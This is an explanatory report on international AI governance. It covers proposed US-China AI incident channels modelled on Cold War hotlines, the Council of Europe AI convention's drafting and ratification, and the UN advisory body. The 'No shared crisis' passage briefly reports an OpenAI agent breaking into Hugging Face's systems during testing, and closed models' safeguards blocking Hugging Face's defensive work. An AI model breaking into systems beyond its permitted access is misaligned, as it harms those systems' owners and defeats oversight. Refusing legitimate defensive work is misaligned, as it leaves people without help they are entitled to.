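The United States and the Soviet Union were to send urgent notices over the hotline. Little is publicly known about how often either side did. They later extended the arrangement, agreeing in 1987 to open special centres for routine notices and in 1988 to give advance notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch.

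The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the agreement on incidents at sea after dangerous encounters between their forces. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed in the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and they signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It forbids crews to stage mock attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and requires ships to stay clear of the other side's formations. Each government must also give a few days' warning of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft.

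Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, American and Soviet naval officers handled complaints through their attachés and met regularly to review incidents. They continued this through the hostile early 1980s, and serious incidents became rarer. The agreement covered only the high seas, though, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in waters the Soviet Union claimed.

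### Hotlines between Washington and Beijing

In 1997 Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed to open a secure telephone link between their capitals, and a military line followed in 2008. The military line allows each side 48 hours to respond, and American officials have complained that sometimes nobody picks up, according to *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by the Dominican Republic Post. After the United States shot down a suspected Chinese surveillance balloon in 2023, Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin.

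The line has apparently helped at least once. In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if the United States were going to attack. Ruhl counts this as a success, and Milley's assurance resembles Johnson's message about the *Liberty*.

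The two countries also have an agreement that loosely resembles the 1972 one. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 commits their officers to regular meetings on safety at sea, but it sets no rules of conduct for ships. China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, and resumed them in April 2024. The Soviet navy valued contact with the Americans because relations were bad, whereas China has more often withheld contact to show displeasure. This is a serious problem for any channel meant for emergencies.

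### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after China signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed to hold government talks on AI, restore contacts between their militaries and work against the trade in fentanyl ingredients. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, recalls in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced of the need to cooperate, but saw it as much less urgent than the Americans did.

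The leaders had not settled what the talks would cover. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that "AI" in such meetings could mean anything from self-driving cars to face-swapping apps, and advised officials to choose specific problems.

The Geneva meeting took place on 14 May 2024. Roughly nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a hotel, according to The Japan Times. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led an American team of technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Four people who attended said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* that the Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to American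 export controls on chips.

The two governments issued separate statements rather than a joint one. In its statement, China took "a stern stance on the US restrictions and pressure", according to RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024). The lack of a result was not a surprise, because an American official had said beforehand that the talks were not meant to produce deliverables.

American commentators usually blame the mismatch between the delegations. Singer wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the two sides had expected different conversations. But the mismatch may have reflected Beijing's priorities. If Beijing thought the real subject was export controls, diplomats were the right people to send, and adding engineers would not have changed those priorities.

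Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence took more than a year to negotiate, according to Sullivan (2026) in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. China was suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies.

The Lima statement calls for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which would still allow a government to use AI to detect missiles or recommend targets. Press accounts sometimes overstate it as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. MacCarthy and Schonander add that it was not a formal agreement, and that neither side made its policy depend on the other's. The statement also had a recent source in American policy. The United States committed itself to human control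 in 2022, and a State Department official publicly asked China to do the same in May 2024. The Soviet-American agreements of 1963 to 1972, which dealt with messages, accidents and ships, contain no equivalent sentence.

### The return to talks in 2026

Sullivan advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but says it didn't seem interested. The administration's attitude changed after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports, citing officials, that Mythos had alarmed both governments.

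Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

Bessent proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security when he met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Four days later China's commerce ministry announced that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The ministry evidently meant the first in the new series, excluding the earlier talks in Geneva. Trump wrote the same day that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Justice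 Department was America's guardrail.

Written statements followed the leaders' summit in Washington that week. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) both list a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The wording is nearly identical, so officials almost certainly negotiated it. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The American text also schedules the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text has "in November", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

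In the Chinese text, the two militaries also agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This is separate from the AI channel, and neither government has said whether the memorandum will cover military AI.

Both texts omit nearly all the details needed to operate the channel. Neither names an office to receive messages or sets a deadline for replies. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would owe the other. Even the 1963 hotline memorandum, which created no duty to communicate, specified the equipment, the route and each government's responsibility for delivery.

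Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November in Shenzhen. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to a summary by the news aggregator BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific in a television interview the next day, saying that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then narrowed this to say that no *major* military operation should begin without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

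The version that covers any military decision would apply to a drone that picks its own target, while the version that covers major operations might not. The evidence for the agreement is Bessent's spoken account, and neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Lima sentence has firmer support because Biden and Xi stated it jointly. In AsiaOne's report, Bessent did not mention the incident channel or the exchange due that month.

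### Who cited the Soviet agreements

The clearest official reference to Cold War diplomacy came the day before the Geneva talks, when an anonymous senior American official said they would continue Cold War efforts with the Soviet Union to prevent a nuclear war, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). The mention of the Soviet Union is the reporter's paraphrase, while the official's quoted words refer to a "long history of engaging with competitors on issues of global safety and security". This is rather thin evidence that Soviet-American diplomacy in general was a stated model for the talks, and it does not show that the official had the hotline or either of the later agreements in mind.

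By 2026 American officials were pointing to a different precedent. Before the Beijing summit, a senior official said the White House wanted a channel like the ones it already had with China "in many areas". Sullivan sees some merit in comparing AI diplomacy with nuclear arms control, but he wrote this a year after leaving office. The September texts name no precedent. Berkowitz mentions a comparison with a Cold War "red telephone", but it came from observers.

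Advisers and analysts have been much more specific. A commission that Congress created to study AI and national security proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of China has recommended the 1972 agreement as a model for managing competition with the United States. Ruhl reports both proposals but preferred the agreements of 1963 and 1971. Ruhl also manages a fund that paid for a study of the commission's proposal. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, takes the 1998 Chinese-American maritime agreement as its main precedent. The 1998 agreement is closer to what the White House official described.

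This evidence shows only that the AI incident channel resembles the Soviet hotline. Its designers have not published any rules, so nobody can yet show that they copied one.

### Whether an incident channel suits AI

The argument for a channel is that an accident can be hard to tell from an attack. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argued that a government could easily mistake a false warning or an unintended cyber operation for a hostile act, and would have little time to check. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the argument has support on the Chinese side too. Ruhl gave the example of an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. A quick message could tell the Chinese military that the drone's actions were unintended. The 1971 agreement was meant to address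 the same kind of problem.

Notifying the other government of an incident also avoids the problem of verification, which Sullivan considers harder for AI than for missiles. The other government still has to believe the warning, so it helps to have sent honest warnings before.

Ruhl wanted to go further and have each country announce large training runs and new military AI systems in advance, as the 1971 agreement required for some missile launches. This analogy is weaker because a training run can stay secret, and competitors could learn from the announcement how far ahead or behind a company is. A government has little to lose by announcing a missile test that radar can detect anyway.

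#### No shared crisis

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. Nothing comparable has happened with AI. Ruhl argued in 2024 that governments could not safely wait for an AI equivalent of that crisis, which is true but doesn't explain why they would act sooner. Alarm over Mythos led the United States and China to resume talks, but they have not yet published a procedure.

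The agreements of 1971 and 1972 offer a better reply, because both followed a run of smaller accidents. AI had caused several such accidents by late 2026. During testing that summer, an OpenAI agent broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Xiao noted that an open-source Chinese model helped contain the incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team when it tried to use them for defence. The incident shows that an AI failure in one country can require help from another. However, the help came from software that anyone could download, without any message between governments.

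#### Private developers

The Soviet and American governments owned their nuclear weapons, so they were likely to learn of an accident quickly. An AI company may know about an incident days before its government does, and might prefer not to report it. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and safety specialists understand the systems but only governments can manage a national crisis.

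Two kinds of arrangement could narrow the gap. Xiao proposes starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, and Godek and Elmgren propose including industry representatives in working groups under a joint coordinating body. Neither would oblige companies to report serious incidents, so each country would need a domestic rule requiring developers to tell the government about them quickly, or would have to rely on developers' goodwill. Two American developers showed some goodwill in September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council for a system of shared incident alerts.

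#### Export controls

China protested against American chip controls at the Geneva meeting, and could refuse to cooperate on incidents unless the United States loosens the controls. According to Roytburg, loosening them was one of Xi's main requests in September 2026. Singer rejects any exchange of chips for safety promises, as do MacCarthy and Schonander. All three want the two subjects kept apart, and so does Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who favours tighter controls.

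Xiao considers the separation harder to maintain because new sanctions just before a meeting damage the confidence that technical talks need, and asked both governments to avoid them. The United States nevertheless tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen summit. The leaders still met and, by Bessent's account, agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The chip dispute evidently does not prevent short statements of principle, but it may still prevent a frank exchange of technical details, and the Geneva talks are a discouraging example.

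#### Unclear incidents

"AI incident" is harder to define than the events covered by the Cold War agreements. A sailor can recognise a collision, and the 1971 agreement listed the events that required a warning, but the term "AI incident" could mean a chatbot giving bad advice or an agent attacking a power grid. If the threshold for notification is too low, officials will learn to ignore the messages, and if it is too high, they will have no practice when a serious one arrives. Godek and Elmgren therefore propose starting with shared definitions, then adding routine exchanges of information, notification procedures and a joint review after each incident. This sequence resembles the regular naval reviews under the 1972 agreement more than the hotline.

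Regular use might also help with China's habit of leaving calls unanswered. Godek and Elmgren think Chinese-American dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some practical value. The maritime meetings met all of those conditions fairly well, but China still suspended them over Taiwan, so they support this view only in part. A response time of 48 hours would be useless in Ruhl's other example, in which an AI system in a third country starts trying to access critical infrastructure and the two governments have minutes to act.

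### Technical exchange or negotiation

After the Beijing summit in May 2026, American specialists disagreed about how ambitious talks with China should be. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted officials with technical expertise to compare how they test models and reduce risks, without negotiating or making concessions. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this a "parallel" approach, because each country adopts safeguards for its own reasons rather than in exchange for the other's. Singer also favoured narrow talks about testing for extreme risks. He argued that the chances of success were better than in 2024 because Chinese researchers had begun running their own tests for such risks. He would still withhold some information, such as specialised biological knowledge that developers feed into their models.

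McGuire wanted the talks to produce agreements that would probably put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo proposed a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. In September, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the governments to discuss the speed of development itself. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* took a middle position, proposing that the governments start with easy exchanges of information and move on to political cooperation as those succeed.

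MacCarthy and Schonander objected to negotiating because they thought the two countries did not trust each other enough. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argued instead that talks could drift into binding limits that would let other countries catch up with the United States. It cited the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Cold War agreements give this concern some basis, since the talks that led to the accidents agreement of 1971 also led to limits on missiles a year later. But Washington and Moscow had opened those talks to limit missiles, so they hardly drifted into those limits, and the hotline existed for years without leading to any limit on weapons.

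The September announcement went further than MacCarthy and Schonander had expected. In July they had judged Triolo's crisis mechanism to be more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase, though they allowed for urgent contact between meetings. The governments had now promised an incident channel, but without Triolo's red lines. Bessent and He, both economic officials, had discussed the channel in the same New York meetings as tariffs. MacCarthy and Schonander had warned against something close to this mixing of subjects, but it produced a promise within a week. The governments will need the engineers and security specialists whom MacCarthy and Schonander wanted in the talks to define an incident and decide who must answer a message.

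## The Council of Europe's AI convention and earlier treaties

The Council of Europe's AI convention will be legally binding on the governments that ratify it, unlike the statements that the US and Chinese governments issued. It is number 225 in the Council's treaty series, so its drafters had plenty of earlier texts to work from. They reused many clauses but left out a court that hears complaints from individuals, the feature the Council is best known for.

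### From a feasibility study to a treaty

On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council's member governments, asked a new Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, credits the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, with taking the lead that year. Rotenberg runs an AI policy advocacy group and took part in drafting the convention.

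Countries outside Europe were involved early. Justicia's *Council of Europe starts work on legally-binding AI treaty* (2020) lists the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Vatican and Israel as observers at an online meeting in July 2020. All 47 members attended, including Russia, which the Council expelled in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine.

CAHAI adopted its feasibility study in December 2020. One option was to update existing treaties, by adding an AI protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights or revising the conventions on cybercrime and data protection, according to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework*. Another was to write a new treaty. The committee concluded that existing rules did not give enough legal certainty and proposed a new framework of binding and non-binding texts, according to Inside Privacy's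 *The Council of Europe Publishes Feasibility Study on Developing a Legal Instrument*.

A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would have put rights relating to AI under the supervision of the European Court of Human Rights, but countries outside the Council of Europe could not have joined it. A new treaty could admit the United States, Canada and Japan, which was probably one reason for choosing it. The cybercrime and data protection conventions were also too narrow to cover AI as a whole.

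A successor committee negotiated the text at ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. The 46 remaining members took part, along with the European Union and 11 other states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Representatives of 68 companies, campaign groups and other organisations attended as observers. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

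### What five older treaties offered

The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 is the Council's strongest treaty. A person who believes a member state has violated their rights can complain to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts.

Convention 108, opened for signature in 1981, protects people when governments and companies process their personal data by computer. Its drafters left the word "European" out of the title and let the Council invite outside states to join. Rotenberg counts 46 Council members and nine other states that have ratified it. The nine include Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay, which also helped negotiate the AI treaty.

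The Council's Oviedo Convention of 1997 applied human rights to a particular field of technology, biomedicine. It requires doctors to obtain informed consent before treatment, for example, and bans altering a person's genes to change those of their descendants. Governments can add protocols on narrower subjects, and the first, in 1998, banned human cloning.

The Budapest Convention on cybercrime of 2001 showed that the United States would join a Council of Europe treaty. American officials helped draft it, and the United States ratified it in 2006. Parties must criminalise acts such as hacking and help one another obtain electronic evidence. The United States could not accept a duty to criminalise racist material online because its constitution protects such speech, so negotiators put that duty in a separate protocol, which the United States has not joined.

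The 1995 framework convention on national minorities consists mostly of general duties, such as promoting equality and supporting minority cultures, which each government carries out through its own laws. It gives individuals no right to complain to an international body. Governments report regularly on what they have done, and a committee of independent experts examines the reports.

The explanatory report published with the AI treaty does not include any of the five older treaties in its list of the main texts the drafters took into account. The list contains only documents from 2019 onwards, including the OECD's AI principles, the Hiroshima Code and the EU's AI Act. The report also mentions the Bletchley Declaration as an inspiration. It cites the older treaties mainly as existing law that governments must continue to respect when they use AI. The case that the AI treaty borrowed from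 them therefore has to rest largely on individual clauses.

### The main articles

The convention applies to AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, from the design of a system to its retirement. It uses the OECD's definition of an AI system. Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless testing could interfere with rights. The exemption probably covers much of what developers do before release, including some of the work that most worries AI safety researchers.

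A government need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. This exemption does not cover ordinary police work. The treaty does not apply to national defence.

The convention requires governments to give effect to seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. They can do so by passing new laws or keeping existing ones. According to the drafters, administrative measures also count, and no provision is meant to create new human rights. A country with good laws on discrimination and data protection might therefore comply with much of the convention without changing anything.

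The rules on remedies are more specific. When a system could significantly affect human rights, governments must ensure that there are records of how it works and how it is used. People affected must, where appropriate, receive enough information to challenge a decision that relied substantially on the system, and must be able to complain to a national authority. People should also be told when they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious or telling them would defeat the purpose of using it, as in some police operations.

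Governments must also ensure that risks are assessed repeatedly during a system's life, with testing before first use where appropriate. In 2021 CAHAI suggested sorting systems into low, high and unacceptable risk, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. The treaty has no such categories, and each government decides how strict its measures should be.

Each party must appoint at least one independent national body to oversee compliance, and must report within two years to a Conference of the Parties. The Conference, made up of government representatives, can discuss problems, recommend interpretations and help settle disputes. It can also restrict the participation of a state that the Council has expelled for serious violations, a clause almost certainly written with Russia in mind.

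The table compares parts of the convention with older texts.

| AI convention | Older text | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of national defence | The Council's founding Statute of 1949 | The drafters acknowledge taking the language from it |
| Accessible and effective remedies | European Convention on Human Rights, and similar UN and American treaties | The drafters acknowledge using their legal terms |
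| Protection of existing rights | European Convention on Human Rights | Both clauses begin "Nothing in this Convention shall be construed as limiting" |
| Freedom to give wider protection | Convention 108 and the Oviedo Convention | Almost the same sentence in all three |
| Public debate | Oviedo Convention | Both call for public discussion of social, economic, legal and ethical implications |
| Limited duties for federal states | Budapest Convention | Nearly the same wording |
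| Consultation between parties | Budapest Convention | Both include sharing news of "significant legal, policy or technological developments" |
| Entry into force | Budapest Convention | Both need five ratifications, at least three from Council members |
| Regular government reports | Framework convention on national minorities | Similar method, different wording and deadline |

The drafters' own statements establish the source of the first two clauses. The Budapest wording is distinctive, but later Council treaties repeat some of it, so the drafters may have copied it from one of those. The public debate clause has a firmer link to Oviedo. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December still had Oviedo's words "in the light, in particular, of relevant", followed, as in Oviedo, by a list of implications. For the reporting clause, the only evidence is a resemblance, and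 many treaties require reports.

The largest omission is that the convention has no complaints procedure of its own. Under it, a person can complain to a national authority, but not to the Conference of the Parties or an international court. People in the Council's member states can still go to the European Court of Human Rights if the use of AI has violated one of their rights under the 1950 convention. People in the United States, Canada or Japan have no equivalent. The drafters also left out an independent expert committee like the one that examines reports on minorities, so governments will review one another. The Conference may propose ways to bring in experts, but it does not have to.

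### The dispute over private companies

By December 2023 governments still had not agreed whether the treaty should cover private companies. The draft contained three options:

- The treaty would apply in the same way to every AI activity that could interfere with human rights, whether a government or a company was responsible.
- It would apply to public authorities and those acting for them, while governments would take "appropriate steps" on other companies.
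- It would have the same broad scope for both, but governments could deal with the risks from companies "progressively".

The final text requires governments to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, governments must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. Each government must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to these companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time.

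If a welfare office uses AI to refuse someone a benefit, and this significantly affects the person's rights, every party must apply the treaty's rules on information, challenges and complaints. If a bank uses the same software to refuse a loan, a government that has chosen to apply the treaty to companies must extend those rules to the bank. A government that has chosen other measures must still address the risk, but the drafters say voluntary measures can count, which might include a code of conduct that the bank has agreed to follow.

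The compromise is closest to the second option because it treats public authorities and companies separately. However, "shall address" imposes a firmer duty than "appropriate steps", and the public declarations let other governments see which approach each has chosen.

The European Commission and campaign groups wanted the treaty to cover companies. In April 2024 the Parliamentary Assembly called the different treatment of companies "a significant loophole". It argued that the European Court's case law already requires states to protect people from abuses by private companies, so the new treaty should not suggest that this duty is optional. The Assembly still approved the draft unanimously, by 66 votes.

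The December draft does not show which governments supported each option. Press reports in early 2024 named the United States as the main supporter of leaving companies out. A later State Department statement, quoted by Rotenberg, fits those reports. It described the convention as a baseline for "rights-respecting AI activities by governments" and did not mention companies in that sentence. The Council of Europe gave a more diplomatic reason for the choice, citing differences between legal systems around the world.

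Other clauses are better evidence that the drafters wanted the United States to join. The article on children's rights refers to national law as well as international obligations. The drafters explain that they had in mind parties that protect children through their own laws but have not ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The United States is the only UN member that has not ratified that convention. The clause on federal states would also let the United States limit its obligations in areas that belong to the individual states, as it did when it ratified the Budapest Convention.

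In 2001, Council of Europe negotiators dealt with racist speech by moving it to a separate protocol. Doing the same with companies would have left the main AI treaty with no rules on most of the industry. The AI treaty's negotiators instead kept companies in the main text and gave each party a choice in how to cover them, so every party accepted at least some duty.

### Other changes after December 2023

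Governments weakened or dropped several other rules between the draft and the final text. Most of the stronger wording was in square brackets, which marked passages still under negotiation, so governments were often rejecting proposals rather than going back on something they had agreed.

- **Bans.** Under the draft, governments would have had to set up ways to suspend or ban uses of AI considered incompatible with human rights. Under the treaty, they must only "assess the need" for such measures.
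- **Whistleblowers.** The draft had an article protecting people who report harmful AI activities. The drafters now mention such protection in the explanatory report, as something governments could consider.
- **Health and the environment.** A separate article on preserving health, and possibly the environment, became a reference in the preamble.
- **National security.** Three of the four proposals covered only "essential" interests, a word that the final text omits. Several also exempted activities only "if" they complied with international law. The treaty exempts them "with the understanding that" they do, which sounds less like a condition.

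Governments strengthened one passage by making a bracketed proposal on detecting AI-generated content part of the main article on transparency, although each government still chooses its own measures.

### Signatures and ratifications

Ten parties signed on the opening day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026: the EU, 15 of the 19 Council members outside the EU, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Rotenberg's higher figure of 37 for January 2025 counts the 27 EU countries separately.

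Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026).

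The Council of Europe had recorded no further ratification by 26 November, so the treaty was not in force. The EU is not a member of the Council, so at least two of the three missing ratifications must come from members. Because of a waiting period of just over three months, the treaty could not take effect before April 2027 even if all three arrived in December.

Three signatories had declared how they would deal with companies. The EU will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them through its AI Act, Norway will also apply these to companies, and Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures. The United States had made no declaration and had not ratified the treaty. President Biden's administration signed it, but President Trump's has rejected global governance of AI, so ratification before 2029 looks unlikely. The concessions have so far obtained only an American signature,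 though two years without ratification do not by themselves show that the strategy has failed. The United States took almost five years to ratify the Budapest Convention, under a government that supported it.

### Whether the convention can become stronger

Besides the rules on companies, critics object to the treaty's vagueness and the way it was drafted. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned in March 2024 that the draft was so general and "largely declarative" that countries would apply it in different ways. That would undermine one purpose of the treaty, which was to give AI developers common rules. Civil society groups complained that governments had excluded them from the drafting itself, though observers attended the committee's meetings.

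The treaty's drafters expect parties that have not applied it to companies to develop their approach as they regulate the private sector, and they left room for later agreements on particular subjects. Rotenberg thinks American support could encourage other states outside the Council of Europe to join, as it did with the Budapest Convention.

Several earlier Council of Europe treaties led to stronger obligations or oversight than they first required. When the European Convention on Human Rights took effect in 1953, a state could refuse to let individuals bring complaints against it. Accepting them became compulsory for every member only in 1998. Convention 108, on data protection, did not originally require an independent data protection authority, but a protocol added this in 2001. The EU based its 1995 data protection directive partly on the convention's principles and imposed much more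 detailed duties on companies. Under the Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities, the experts who examine states' reports began visiting the countries concerned, although the treaty does not mention such visits.

Openness has also increased membership in some cases. Rotenberg puts the number of parties to the Budapest Convention at 76. Papua New Guinea, the Seychelles and Kazakhstan joined in 2026, according to the Council of Europe's records for May, September and October.

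The Oviedo Convention is a less encouraging example. Non-member states that helped draft it, including the United States, Canada and Japan, were free to sign but never did, and neither did Germany or the United Kingdom. Its additional protocols have fewer parties than the convention. Countries seem to need a practical reason to join. A government that ratifies the Budapest Convention can ask police in dozens of countries, including the United States, for electronic evidence. Joining Convention 108 can help a country persuade the EU that its data protection is strong enough for it to receive personal data from the EU. The AI convention offers no comparable benefit. Parties share information and encourage others to join, but a country that stays out loses no access to AI models, chips or the European market.

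The improvements also took decades. States did not have to accept individual complaints until 45 years after the human rights convention took effect, and the protocol on independent data protection authorities came 20 years after Convention 108 opened for signature. Companies may release many generations of AI systems in that time.

The Conference of the Parties could act on companies sooner, without amending the treaty, because it decides what governments must include in their reports. It could require each government that chose "other appropriate measures" to explain what those measures are, which companies they cover and what happens when a company ignores them. Governments would then have to defend their choices to one another, although the Conference could not penalize a poor answer.

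## The United Nations panel and dialogue, 2023 to 2026

Fifty-seven states and the European Union negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention, but none of the states was African. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by advisers to UN Secretary-General António Guterres, found that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the convention, the OECD principles and the Bletchley Declaration. This gave the UN a good argument for a project of its own. Guterres had spoken favourably in 2023 of an agency inspired by the IAEA, but in August 2025 the General Assembly instead created a scientific panel and a yearly discussion, neither of which has any power over governments or companies.

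### The advisory body

Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 for 12 months. He chose 39 people from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations. They served in a personal capacity, though some worked for companies that an agency would have supervised. James Manyika of Google co-chaired the body, and its members included Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Mira Murati, then at OpenAI. Ian Bremmer, who had already cited the IPCC as an example for AI, was one of the two rapporteurs.

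The body's terms of reference allowed it to recommend the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency. Guterres also asked it to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect national and industry "prerogatives", which made it awkward to propose a strong agency.

The UN AI Advisory Body (2023) proposed seven functions in its interim report of 21 December 2023 and left open which institution should carry them out. The functions included looking ahead for risks and helping countries work together on data, computing capacity and talent. The final report of September 2024 kept to this approach and warned against dwelling on which older institution is the best model for AI. Crampton and Brad Smith reached the same conclusion in their foreword to Microsoft's volume on the analogies. Crampton's part in both texts probably links them, but either could have influenced the other.

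The advisers still compared a long list of older bodies, and drew four lessons from them:

- Governments need a shared scientific understanding of a problem before they will accept a common policy. The IPCC was the example.
- Experts from industry and government can write strong standards, provided that ignoring them is costly. States can shut airlines out of their markets for failing ICAO's standards, while the FATF relies on damage to a country's reputation.
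- Severe risks need international monitoring. The IAEA does this for nuclear material, and the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009, does it for the financial system.
- Poorer countries need access to the technology. The IAEA offers this in return for safeguards, and CERN offers it through shared research and training.

The advisers thought none of these bodies would suit AI without changes. Nuclear energy depends on particular materials, much of them under state control, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide. AI has none of these features. Regulators can easily tell civil aircraft from military ones, but they cannot make that distinction with a general-purpose model. CERN gathers physicists around shared machines, whereas the advisers wanted AI research to spread across many countries.

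The advisers did not yet recommend an agency. They thought nobody had made the case for one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". The second reason reflected the mood of governments in 2024 rather than whether the world needed an agency, and the advisers were uneasy about relying on it. They suggested that AI governance might grow as limits on chemical weapons had, from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 to a full treaty in 1993. But they also warned that AI moves so fast that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to appear. They listed developments that could justify an agency, such as the prospect of systems that nobody can control, and wanted a scientific panel to watch for them.

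### From the Compact to resolution 79/325

Heads of state and government adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024. In this non-binding agreement on digital policy, they decided to create a scientific panel on AI and to begin a global dialogue. The OECD credits the advisers' recommendations with inspiring governments. The advisers' final report can hardly have changed the Compact, because it came out only three days before the adoption, but they had briefed member states in January, March and April. If they influenced the text, it was probably through those briefings and the interim report.

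The panel and the dialogue were only two of the seven arrangements the advisers had recommended. The others included an AI office in the UN Secretariat and a fund to give poorer countries access to computing power.

The advisers cited four precedents for the panel: the IPCC, the UN committee on atomic radiation, the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments founded in 2012 to assess the state of species and habitats. The advisers added that governments should not replicate any of the four directly.

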